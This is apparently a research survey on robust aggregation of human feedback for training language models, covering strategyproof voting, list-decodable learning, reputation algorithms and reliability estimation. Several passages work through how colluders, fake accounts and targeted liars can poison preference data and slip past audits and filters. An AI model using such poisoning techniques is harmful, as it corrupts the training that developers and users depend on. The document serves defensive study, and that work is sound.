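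Suppose policy B is worth £22 to operator 1, while policy A is worth £20 to operator 2 and £5 to operator 3. A wins by £25 to £22. Operator 1 could make B win by claiming that B is worth £30, but would then have to pay the £25 that the others lose, which is £3 more than B is worth to operator 1.

Operators 2 and 3 can defeat the rule by colluding. If each claims that A is worth £100, A would still win if either one were absent. Neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. Their lie would succeed even if B were worth £90 to operator 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical in real systems.

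Some researchers train a neural network to set the payments in an auction. During training, they search for profitable lies and penalise payment rules that reward lying. An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates how much bidders can gain by lying. The resulting rule then seems to encourage honesty during training but fails against a bidder who finds a more profitable lie.

Hao and Duan's 2024 paper *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes another approach, in which the system combines feedback in a weighted average and gives more weight over time to the operators it learns are most accurate. The operators in this paper want to influence the estimated reward, whereas those in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work care about the final policy.

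Colluders' options depend on how the learner measures accuracy. If it uses outcomes that it can check later, they can answer honestly until they have enough weight and then lie together about something it can't check. If it uses agreement with the weighted majority, they can increase their share of the weight by lying. Suppose four of ten operators collude, and the learner halves an operator's weight whenever they disagree with the majority. On a question that splits the six honest operators evenly, the colluders' side wins by 7 to 3, and the three honest operators on the losing side lose half their weight. If the next question splits the honest operators the same way and the colluders switch sides, the other three lose half their weight too. The colluders now hold 4 of the remaining 7 units, so they win every vote.

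Peer prediction rewards answers by how they relate to other people's answers, so nobody needs to know the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses it among ways to encourage honest feedback. Paying only for agreement would reward people for all choosing the first answer every time. A better scheme pays for agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement between answers to unrelated questions. Suppose honest operators agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on unrelated ones. If full agreement is worth £1, they earn an average of 30p per question. Operators who all choose the first answer every time earn nothing, because they agree 100% of the time in both cases.

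Colluders can agree on a secret code, such as choosing the answer whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet. They then agree on every shared question but only half the time on unrelated ones, which earns them 50p whenever the scheme compares two of them. A colluder compared with an honest operator earns nothing on average. If the scheme pairs operators at random, the code pays better than honesty only when colluders make up more than 60% of the operators.

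A smaller group loses money by using the code. If 20% of operators use it, each earns 10p per question instead of 30p. But if they use it on only one question in a hundred, each loses 20p out of about £30, which anyone who cares about the topic might gladly pay.

### Liars and saboteurs together

Even a strategyproof rule leaves saboteurs some power. Under random dictatorship, one saboteur among 1,000 operators decides one answer in 1,000, and that answer can be as harmful as the system allows. Payments and reputations don't deter saboteurs who are willing to lose money.

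Conversely, a rule that limits the damage from Byzantine operators may still reward self-interested ones for lying. Suppose the five operators in the opening example use a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports. If they are all honest, the rule averages 300, 400 and 500 to get 400. If the operator who wants 500 words claims to want 700, the rule drops 200 and 700 and averages 300, 400 and 600 to get 433. The result is still within the honest range, as the rule guarantees, but it is closer to what the liar wants.

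| Rule | Can a self-interested operator gain by lying? | What can a 20% Byzantine minority do? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Move the result as far as the scale allows |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20% at each end | Yes, within limits | Move the result within the range of honest reports |
| Median | No, if preferences are single-peaked | Move the result within the range of honest reports |
| Random dictatorship | No | Decide 20% of the outcomes |

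The median protects against both self-interested liars and saboteurs when the result is a single number, preferences are single-peaked and fewer than half the operators are Byzantine. It is strategyproof whatever the others report, so self-interested operators still do best by telling the truth, even if some of the others are saboteurs. Their honest reports then help to keep the median within the honest range.

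The combination is harder to guarantee with many features. Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit on the gain from lying holds even if other operators sabotage their data, but their limit on the welfare shortfall assumes that all operators are truthful or follow their own best strategies. If the features form a box and the learner knows the reported weights, each feature is decided by majority vote, so a Byzantine minority can reverse only close votes. When 20% of operators are Byzantine, a feature is safe if more than 62.5% of the honest operators agree on whether it should go up or down.

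All these protections treat each account as a separate person. Under the median, the operator who wanted 600 words gained nothing by lying. But with four extra accounts that also ask for 600, they would control five of the nine reports and make the median 600.

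## What can be guaranteed when honest operators are the minority?

When honest operators are a minority, their feedback can narrow the possibilities to a short list but can't identify the right answer. The learner can then use a few trusted labels to choose from the list. A learner can also do well with very few honest operators if it sees how its decisions turn out, or if it is allowed to decide differently for different users. In this section, a learner is "robust" if it returns a short list containing a good answer, has low regret compared with the best adviser, or has low regret on behalf of honest users.

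Honest operators could realistically be the minority wherever one person can open many accounts. In the literature, α denotes the honest share, 1 − β.

### Five equally coherent groups

Suppose 100 operators compare five answers, A to E, and only 20 of the operators are honest. The honest ones mostly prefer A. The 80 Byzantine operators form four teams of 20. Each team favours a different answer from B to E and makes as many random errors as the honest operators do. The learner then has five groups of 20, and any of them could be the honest one.

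As with two evenly matched groups, the learner must behave the same way whichever group is honest. If it always picks A, it is wrong in four of the five cases. If it picks at random, the probabilities it gives to the five answers add up to 1, so at least one answer gets 20% or less. Therefore, no method can guarantee more than a 20% chance of being right. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit, because they only make it clearer that there are five groups.

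A false group of raters can look just like the honest one. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes an adversary who copies the honest raters' behaviour but shuffles the items. If honest raters give six answers average ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a false group assigns the same six averages to those answers in a different order. Both groups have the same internal agreement and the same proportion of high ratings, so an engineer can't tell which is false from the pattern of ratings alone.

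Real saboteurs may be less organised. If all 80 answered at random, the 20 honest operators would be the only group whose answers agreed. The learner could find that group, but, as with a sole Byzantine operator, it would need evidence from outside the feedback to prove that the group was honest.

### Returning a short list

A learner that can't choose among the five groups can return one candidate answer for each. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns at most *m* candidates, and at least one is guaranteed to be close to what it would have learned from the honest data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed how to do this efficiently for data with many features, even when most of the data is bad.

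To apply this to feedback, we can fit a separate set of reward weights to each operator's comparisons and treat each set as a point. The honest operators' points scatter around their average, and the Byzantine operators' points can be anywhere.

The list needs at least about 1/α candidates, because the adversary can create that many groups and the learner can't safely leave any of them out. It doesn't need many more, because a candidate is plausible only if a share α of the points could have come from honest operators centred on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches the proof. Suppose the plausible candidates are so far apart that at least half of each one's supporting points are closer to it than to any other candidate. If α is 20%, at least 10% of all the points are closest to each candidate, so there can be at most ten candidates.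 With candidates even further apart, the limit approaches five. Halving the honest share doubles these limits.

Charikar and colleagues' algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate, while keeping all the estimates inside a small ellipse. It removes bad points that distort the ellipse by more than a little, since these stand out as outliers. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster and returns one candidate per cluster. Bad points close to the honest points can't move the honest candidate far, and those farther away add a separate candidate without moving the honest one.

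The best candidate is still only roughly right. When the learner is estimating an average, the error is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}},$$

where σ limits how widely the honest points spread in any direction. With α at 20%, this is 3.4σ, leaving out a constant, and more data doesn't reduce it. The learner also needs at least *d*/α points, where *d* is the number of features. That is 50 operators for ten features, but about 20,500 for Llama-2's 4,096.

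Treating each operator as a point matters because the general bound is useless for pooled comparisons. Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model is a form of linear classification, which Charikar and colleagues give as an example where their bound is "essentially vacuous". The bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, or about 2.2 when α is 20%, while a learner that predicts 50% for every comparison has a loss of 0.69.

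A longer list can contain a more accurate candidate. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the honest points follow a bell curve of known shape, the list length needed for an error of τ grows roughly as

$$e^{\log^2(1/\alpha)/\tau^2},$$

with an unknown constant in the exponent. Halving the error therefore multiplies the exponent by four, which turns a list of 10 candidates into one of 10,000. No method can do much better.

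### Selecting with verified labels

Once the learner has a list, it can use a small amount of trustworthy data to choose a candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, where the learner has a large untrusted data set and a few examples verified as honest. They expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose the verified labels are always right and each bad candidate gets half of all questions wrong. If four of five candidates are bad, ten verified labels leave at most a 0.4% chance that any bad one passes every question. With 1,000 candidates, 18 labels give the same protection.

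Subtle sabotage is harder to catch. If a bad candidate differs from the good one on only 1% of questions, ten random questions will miss the difference about 90% of the time. But the learner has the list of candidates, so it can search for questions where they disagree and use its verified labels there. It should also choose these questions after the operators have finished answering, so that no operator can answer honestly only on the questions that will be checked.

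The learner still gets most of its information from the untrusted data. To estimate thousands of weights accurately from verified examples alone, it would need a number of examples that grows with the number of weights. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the number of verified examples needed to select from the list doesn't depend on the number of weights. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the idea to crowd workers' labels, for rules that output yes when a weighted sum passes a threshold.

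Lists and verified examples are partly interchangeable. If three verified examples would be enough to learn from, a learner with none can pick three untrusted examples at random and treat them as verified. With α at 20%, all three are honest one time in 125. A list built from several hundred random triples will therefore almost certainly include a good candidate, but a list that long is of little use without a way to choose from it.

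### Rating a few items directly

Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how many items a manager has to rate personally when most of the workers may be unreliable. Each worker rates randomly selected items for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A share α of the workers are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and rank the items in roughly the same order as the manager, though they may be harsher or more lenient. The other workers may collude and may know how the reliable workers behave.

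The manager wants to find the best fraction *g* of the items, and will accept a selection whose average quality is at most τ below the best possible. Leaving out constants, the manager has to rate about

$$\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha g\tau)\big)}{g\tau^2}$$

items, and each worker has to rate about $1/(g\alpha^3\tau^4)$. Neither number depends on how many workers there are, provided that the number of items grows no faster than the number of workers.

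The method relies on a limit to how many large groups can exist. Reliable workers agree with one another, so they form a group containing a share α of the workforce, and at most 1/α separate groups can be that large. The manager uses their own ratings to decide which group to trust.

Finding the groups is difficult because two workers in a large workforce will rarely have rated any of the same items. The method therefore fills in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Each row marks the items that worker would put in the best fraction *g*. Reliable workers should have nearly identical rows, so the method looks for a table that fits the ratings and has few distinct patterns. It then averages the rows that best match the manager's ratings. Each row can mark only a fraction *g* of the items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving half of all items the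 top rating.

The theorem requires a moderate amount of work from the manager but far too much from the workers. The table assumes that 20% of workers are reliable and leaves out constants. The last column uses a formula that Steinhardt and colleagues hope might be achievable but have not proved.

| Goal | Manager's ratings | Ratings per worker (proved) | Ratings per worker (hoped for) |
|---|---|---|---|
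| Best 25%, within 0.25 | 280 | 128,000 | 130 |
| Best 10%, within 0.1 | 6,200 | 12.5 million | 1,600 |

The manager's number of ratings is close to the minimum possible, at least when the reliable share is no larger than *g*. It depends mostly on the accuracy required and hardly at all on how many workers are honest. If the reliable share fell from 20% to 2%, the manager's number would rise only from 6,200 to about 8,500, but the proved number for each worker would rise a thousandfold.

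### Checking advice against outcomes

If the learner can later observe how good each piece of advice was, one good adviser is enough. The standard method, multiplicative weights, gives each of *N* advisers an initial weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows their advice. It then observes the loss, from 0 to 1, that each adviser's advice would have caused, and multiplies that adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{loss}}$. The constant η controls how fast the learner reacts to losses.

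Let $L$ be the learner's expected total loss after *T* rounds and $L^*$ the best adviser's total loss. The best adviser ends with a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the total weight is at least that. A standard inequality shows that the total weight is also at most $N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

$$L-L^*\le \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the regret is then at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

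With 1,000 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round. With a million advisers it is at most 263, because the bound depends on the number of advisers only through its logarithm.

Suppose one of the 1,000 advisers is always right and the other 999 are always wrong. At first the learner follows the good adviser 0.1% of the time. With η at 0.074, that rises to 50% after 93 rounds and 99.9% after 186. The learner's total loss is about 93. The bad advisers can collude and know the algorithm, as long as they can't predict the learner's random picks.

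However, the bound holds only if the observed losses are true, and in ordinary RLHF the evidence of a bad answer is an operator's report, which may be false. The bound also treats every loss as at most 1. If an adviser gives excellent advice for 9,999 rounds, gains most of the weight, and then recommends something catastrophic, that recommendation counts as only one bad round. The learner may also perform poorly if even the best adviser does.

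### Protecting each honest user

Often only users know whether a decision turned out well. A shopper can report that a recommended merchant was good, but so can somebody the merchant has paid. Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, changes the learner's goal from reducing the total reported loss, which liars can distort, to reducing the loss of honest users only, even though the learner doesn't know who they are.

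In his model, each of *k* users needs *n* decisions, so there are *T* = *kn* rounds. The learner can follow any of *M* decision rules, called experts. After each decision, the user reports the loss, from −1 to 1, that each expert's advice would have caused. Honest users report these losses truthfully, but dishonest users may report anything. For any group of honest users, regret is their total loss minus the total loss they would have had under the single expert that is best for the group.

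If liars could affect an expert's standing without limit, they could ruin a good one. The algorithm prevents this by learning for whom each expert should speak. Besides an overall weight, each expert has a separate level for every user, between 0 (silent) and 1 (speaking fully). Each round has four steps:

1. When a user arrives, multiply each expert's weight by its level for that user, and pick an expert with probability proportional to the result.
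2. Collect the user's report of every expert's loss.
3. Raise the level, for this user only, of each expert whose loss was below the learner's average loss in that round, and lower the level of each expert whose loss was above it.
4. Update the overall weights. An expert at level 0.9 is charged 90% of its own reported loss and 10% of the learner's average loss.

Both updates use multiplicative weights. An expert that is silent for a user receives the average loss, so its share of the total weight does not change.

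Suppose experts X and Y have equal weights, and their levels for an honest user are 0.9 and 0.1. The learner picks X 90% of the time. The user truthfully reports a loss of 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the learner's average loss is 0.1. The learner charges X 0.01 and Y 0.19, so X gains weight.

Now suppose a liar keeps reporting the opposite, a loss of 1 for X and 0 for Y. At first X loses weight, but each false report also lowers X's level for that liar. As the level approaches 0, X incurs only the average loss, and further lies have almost no effect. The liar ends up with Y's decisions, while the honest user still gets X's.

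### Why a dishonest majority doesn't matter

Christiano's proof combines two facts about the expert that best suits the honest group. First, this expert could have done well by speaking for exactly the users in that group. The algorithm learns one level per user for this expert, so the expert's actual performance, relative to the learner's, falls short of that by at most order $\sqrt{Tk}$.

Second, no expert can beat the learner by much in the rounds when it speaks. If it did, its weight would grow until the learner was following it. This limits its advantage to order $\sqrt{T\log M}$. Together, these facts limit the honest group's regret to order

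$$\sqrt{T(\log M+k)}.$$

Neither step requires comparing the size of the honest group with the number of liars. The algorithm doesn't need a list of the honest users, because the honest group appears only in the proof. The same bound therefore holds for every group of honest users at once.

A refined version of the algorithm also learns what share of users each expert suits. If honest users are a minority and make a share α of the decisions, the average regret of each honest user is at most of order

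$$\sqrt{n\left(\frac{\log M}{\alpha k}+\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)}.$$

The first term covers the search for a good expert, which the honest users share. The second covers each user's own search for which of about 1/α groups they belong to. In effect, each user chooses from a short list, using their own experience as the verified data. Christiano points out that the second term is unavoidable if the users really form 1/α unrelated groups.

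The table shows the regret per decision for 1,000 users, 200 of them honest, and a million experts, leaving out constants.

| Decisions per user | Each user learns alone | Christiano's algorithm | Honest users know who is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.0026 |

Pooling helps here because there are so many experts to search. With only five experts, these formulas show no benefit over learning alone.

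The guarantee also holds when honest users disagree. If the 200 honest users form two groups of 100 with incompatible tastes, the bound applies to each group separately, so neither has to outvote the other. With 100 decisions per user, the regret per decision rises only from 0.13 to about 0.16.

The algorithm is demanding in practice because users have to report how every expert's advice would have turned out, including advice the learner didn't follow. The learner must also store a number for each pair of user and expert, which is a billion numbers in this example. Christiano's thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), removes the first requirement with a method that needs a report only on the decision the user received, but this method has higher regret.

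### Using links between users

The thesis also shows how a social network can reduce the damage. Without one, liars add regret of order $\sqrt{n\beta}$ for each honest user. If the learner knows which users are linked, the β in this term becomes β<sub>link</sub>, the share of honest users' links that lead to dishonest users. That share can be small even on a website where most accounts are fake, because a person there may still have very few fake friends.

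Suppose 80% of users are dishonest but only 1% of honest users' links lead to them. The two formulas give 0.89 and 0.10 after one decision each, and 8.9 and 1.0 after 100. The smaller bound is useful from the first decision, before a new user has reported anything.

The algorithm achieves this by sharing what it learns between linked users. For each expert, it keeps a table of how likely each pair of users is to belong in the same group, and it favours groupings that cut few links. If an expert suits one user, its level also rises for linked users. The algorithm assumes every user has the same number of links.

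An adversary can weaken the bound by persuading many honest people to accept fake friends, which directly raises β<sub>link</sub>. The bound is also an average over the honest group, so users at the edge of the network, with few honest friends, may do much worse than the rest. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that attacks at the edge of a network defeat some methods that use links to detect fake accounts. Those methods differ from Christiano's, but they also rely on there being few links between honest and fake users.

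### Deciding whom to trust

Christiano had earlier applied the same goal to reputation systems, in which users decide whether to deal with one another. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives the example of a community whose members can do each other favours. Alice can give up 1 unit of value to give Bob 1.5 units on average, though he actually receives either 0 or 3. If Bob reports that he received nothing, nobody else can tell whether he is lying, Alice didn't do the favour, or the favour happened to bring no benefit.

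The protocol keeps a probability of interaction for every pair of users and adjusts it after each report. It also tracks how much each user owes the community, so that people who take favours without returning them gradually lose influence. Every honest group simultaneously does nearly as well as if its members had dealt only with one another. Over *n* rounds per user, each dishonest user causes the honest group a loss of at most order $n^{2/3}$. Christiano also proved that under any protocol this loss must sometimes be at least order $n^{1/2}$ for each dishonest user, because recognising them takes that much experience.

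The published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), states that the system approaches optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, even when most users are malicious. This number doesn't grow with the size of the community, but it can be huge. In the favours example with 20% honest users, the honest members' guaranteed average gain after *n* rounds per user is 0.1*n* minus a term of order $15n^{2/3}$. If the constant factor in that term is 1, the guaranteed gain isn't positive until about 3.4 million rounds per user.

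The protocol only accepts or rejects interactions that somebody has proposed, so it can't find the best merchant among hundreds. Christiano also notes that it isn't incentive-compatible, so honest users may gain by departing from it.

### One policy for everyone

Making different decisions for different people works well for recommendations. If someone lies and praises a bad restaurant, the system can recommend it to that person without affecting anyone else. The same reasoning applies to the tone and length of a chatbot's replies.

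The learner doesn't produce one safe policy for everyone. A dishonest user who always reports that dangerous instructions are the best answer will eventually get dangerous instructions. The regret bound counts only the losses from decisions made for honest users, so it excludes the harm this does to other people. If 800 of 1,000 users are dishonest, the learner can satisfy the theorem while giving all 800 harmful answers.

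A company that needs a single rule for what its chatbot will tell anyone therefore has to choose among the five equally coherent groups again, and it needs verified labels or observable outcomes to do so. It can rely on each user's own feedback only for choices that affect nobody else.

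## Can a learner catch a Byzantine operator without silencing honest dissent?

A learner can catch many careless operators, but it can't reliably tell a careful saboteur from an honest person with an unusual opinion. It can limit each person's influence without judging who is honest, but these limits fail if one person can pose as several people. In this section, a defence is robust if it limits the damage from Byzantine operators and still lets honest minorities affect the result.

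### How common is bad feedback?

Most of the recent evidence comes from online surveys, which recruit from some of the same platforms as labelling projects. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged respondents who repeatedly copied and pasted text suspiciously or who admitted using a language model. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They couldn't confirm that the flagged people had used a model, and some who admitted it may have been clicking at random.

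Fully automated respondents seem rarer, though estimates differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and hasn't let outsiders check the detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% to 41% of respondents failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

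Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than automation. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, investigated accounts that looked like bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they showed problem respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The respondents used the Indian names 96% of the time, and video interviews confirmed that they were people, often with poor English, who filled in surveys for money.

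None of these studies measured sabotage. The closest figure comes from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), in which crowd workers rated a sample of users' messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. They rated 31% of the messages as poor and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of the sample. But being rude to a chatbot is different from trying to corrupt its training. Engineers can therefore estimate how much carelessness to expect from a platform, but they have no comparable estimate for sabotage.

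### Estimating who is reliable

If several operators judge the same comparisons, a learner can estimate their error rates without knowing any right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RLHF. For each operator $j$, the learner keeps a table of the probabilities $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ that the operator reports $y$ when the true preference is $t$. It then repeats two steps.

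First, it uses the current tables to estimate the true preference for each comparison. If $p_t$ is how common preference $t$ is overall, and $y_j$ is operator $j$'s report, then

$$P(t\mid \text{reports})=\frac{p_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{t'}p_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_j}}.$$

Second, it uses these estimates to update each operator's table. Suppose the current tables put operator 1 at 90% accuracy and operators 2 and 3 at 60% each. Operator 1 prefers A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds for A are now 9 × (2/3)², or 4 to 1, so the more reliable operator outweighs the other two. The learner then credits operator 1 with 0.8 of a right answer and the others with 0.2 each.

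The method copes well with simple kinds of bad operator. It soon gives no weight to someone who answers at random, and it can flip the answers of someone who always inverts them. But the formula multiplies the operators' probabilities together, which assumes that they make errors independently. Operators who all paste in the same language model's verdicts break this assumption. In Xu and Malkin's survey, people suspected of using a model gave answers much more alike than other people's. If labellers did the same, the method would wrongly treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

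Huang and colleagues also give less weight in training to comparisons that reliable operators disagree on. This keeps the model from learning too much from close calls, but it also reduces the influence of subjects that divide honest people.

A second way to check operators is to mix in questions with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) examines them as a way to encourage careful preference labelling. They catch people who aren't reading but are less useful against automation, because AI agents now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026). Many preference questions also have no agreed answer to check against, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes to real differences between annotators.

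The third check is how often an operator agrees with others on the same question. This check and golden questions are both poorly suited to a chatbot's ordinary users, who write their own prompts and rarely judge the same answers as anyone else. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users should choose each about equally often.

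Cai and Li point out that taste and attention can be impossible to separate. A user who pays full attention and prefers the stronger model's answers 60% of the time produces the same results as one who would always prefer them but pays attention only 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. They solve this by assuming that users have similar tastes. An attentive user who honestly prefers the weaker model's style then looks careless, and the filter discards their votes.

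### Lying only where it matters

Suppose an operator judges 1,000 comparisons and lies about 24 of them, all on one topic. If honest operators match the estimated truth 73% of the time on average, most of them will score between about 70% and 76% by chance. The lies lower this operator's expected score by at most 2.4 points, to 70.6%, still within the normal range. The operator also passes every golden question, because the engineers have no agreed answers on that topic. On the other 976 comparisons, the operator agrees with others as usual.

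Careful liars can even gain influence under Dawid and Skene's method. An honest operator gives their own opinion, which is sometimes unusual. A liar who predicts what the majority will say can match the estimated truth more often, perhaps 95% of the time. When this liar finally votes for a wrong answer, the vote contributes odds of 19 to 1 for that answer. Two honest operators who each match the estimated truth 73% of the time produce combined odds of only about 7 to 1 against it, so the liar outvotes both.

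Filters can also make the damage worse. Ju and colleagues trained a program to recognise offensive messages, using data in which half the users were trolls. When the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the program's error rate was 31%. Removing suspicious users, and then suspicious messages from those who remained, reduced it to 12%. Another kind of troll submitted only offensive messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. With these trolls, the error rate was 21% without a filter, and five of the six filtering methods raised it to between 28% and 38%.

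A likely reason is that the filters checked labels using models trained on the same corrupted data, so true labels could look like mistakes. Against these trolls, only 29% of the messages that the simplest filters flagged had false labels. The experiments were small, with 200 training messages and about ten per user, and they used programmed trolls rather than real ones.

### Random audits

Checking labels at random has an advantage over the other methods because the operator can't know which ones the engineers will check. If they check each label with probability 2% and always recognise a false one, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ false labels is $1-0.98^m$.

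| False labels | Chance of catching at least one at a 2% audit rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

The audit almost always catches someone who lies a lot, but it usually misses the 24 well-chosen lies that reversed a topic in an earlier example. A 95% chance of catching at least one of them would require checking about 12% of all labels. But if engineers already suspect a particular topic, and it has 100 comparisons, checking 15 of those at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 24.

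When engineers find one false label, they can recheck all of that operator's work, but this exposes the other false labels only if they came from the same operator. If 24 operators each gave one false label, a 2% audit would find about 0.5 of them on average and leave the rest in place.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the auditor always recognises a false label. On matters of taste, the auditor's label is just another opinion. Suppose the auditor always picks the majority's answer and honest operators pick it 73% of the time. In an audit of 20 labels, an honest operator disagrees with the auditor about 5.4 times on average. An operator who lies in 24 of 1,000 comparisons disagrees about 5.8 times. A rule strict enough to catch that operator would also punish almost every honest one.

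### When dissent looks like sabotage

Suppose 100 operators rate an answer to a travel question on a scale of 1 to 10. Ninety-two rate it 7. The other eight use wheelchairs and rate it 1, because the recommended route has stairs. The average is 6.52.

Now suppose the learner uses a trimmed mean that drops the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of ratings. The low trim removes all eight ratings of 1 and two of the 7s, and the high trim removes ten more 7s. The result is exactly 7, so the eight operators have no effect. With a group of 12, two of its ratings would remain and the result would be 6.85. Trimmed likelihood, which drops the comparisons that fit the scores worst, can remove a small group's comparisons in the same way.

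As in the earlier example of 100 machines, some error is unavoidable, because eight saboteurs could have submitted the same ratings. The honest average is 6.52 if the eight are honest and 7 if they are Byzantine, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.24 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). Let $G^2$ be the average squared distance between each honest participant's gradient and the honest average. If a share β of participants may be Byzantine, no method can guarantee a squared error below a constant times $\beta G^2$, however long it trains. In the travel example, using distances between ratings instead of gradients, $\beta G^2$ is about 0.21, and the unavoidable squared error is 0.24², or 0.058, about a quarter of that.

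Disagreement can also lower the share of Byzantine operators that a learner can withstand. Suppose the learner must decide how many words of medical warning to add to an answer. Of 100 operators, 80 are honest but don't care, ten are honest and want 50 words, and ten are Byzantine and claim to want 1,050. Honest operators outnumber Byzantine ones nine to one, but most have no preference that would help the learner tell which group of ten is honest. The learner therefore can't guarantee to get closer than 500 words to what the honest operators want, and a bigger lie would make the error bigger.

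*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. Its measure of disagreement has a fixed part, $G^2$, and a part that grows with the squared length of the average honest gradient, multiplied by $B^2$. The breakdown point is then

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

If $B$ is zero, the breakdown point is the familiar one half. In the medical warnings example, $B^2$ is 8 and the breakdown point is 10%.

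These limits are proven, but only under certain conditions. When honest people agree on a question, both parts of the disagreement are zero and the limits don't constrain the learner. The limits also apply only to a single result for everyone, so a learner could still give wheelchair users different travel advice. And they assume that the learner has only the reports. If engineers know from another source that the eight raters really use wheelchairs, they can tell the two cases apart and keep the ratings.

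*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses results of this kind to argue much more broadly that a large model can't be both highly accurate and strongly secure, because high accuracy seems to require memorising huge amounts of data written by users, who differ greatly and include fake accounts. Having many features makes the problem worse, because small honest differences on each one add up to a large total distance, as with the long reports in an earlier example.

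The argument is strongest for training on text or votes from millions of unknown people. It is weaker for a small team of labellers, because a company can interview them, give them overlapping work and check their most important judgements. The limits also apply to the worst case, in which liars imitate a plausible group of honest people and the learner has no other evidence. They show that no method can guarantee perfect safety using such data alone, but they don't measure how unsafe any particular model is.

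### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Filtering can change which requests count as harmful, even when there is no sign of sabotage. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline requests. The raters' disagreement was partly systematic. For example, people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings.

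Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used these ratings to test the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. They report that it reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. According to their appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators per request and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators, however, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

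Even 11.3% is a substantial change. Removing the less consistent annotators makes the resulting standard stricter, because they rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the permissive ratings. They found that people can be strikingly inconsistent. For example, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two very similar requests for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems.

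But their measure of inconsistency may also penalise careful judgement. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. The requests within a theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so someone who rates each one by its severity will vary more within a theme than someone who rates them all as equally harmful. Filtering by this measure could remove the person who made the finer distinctions.

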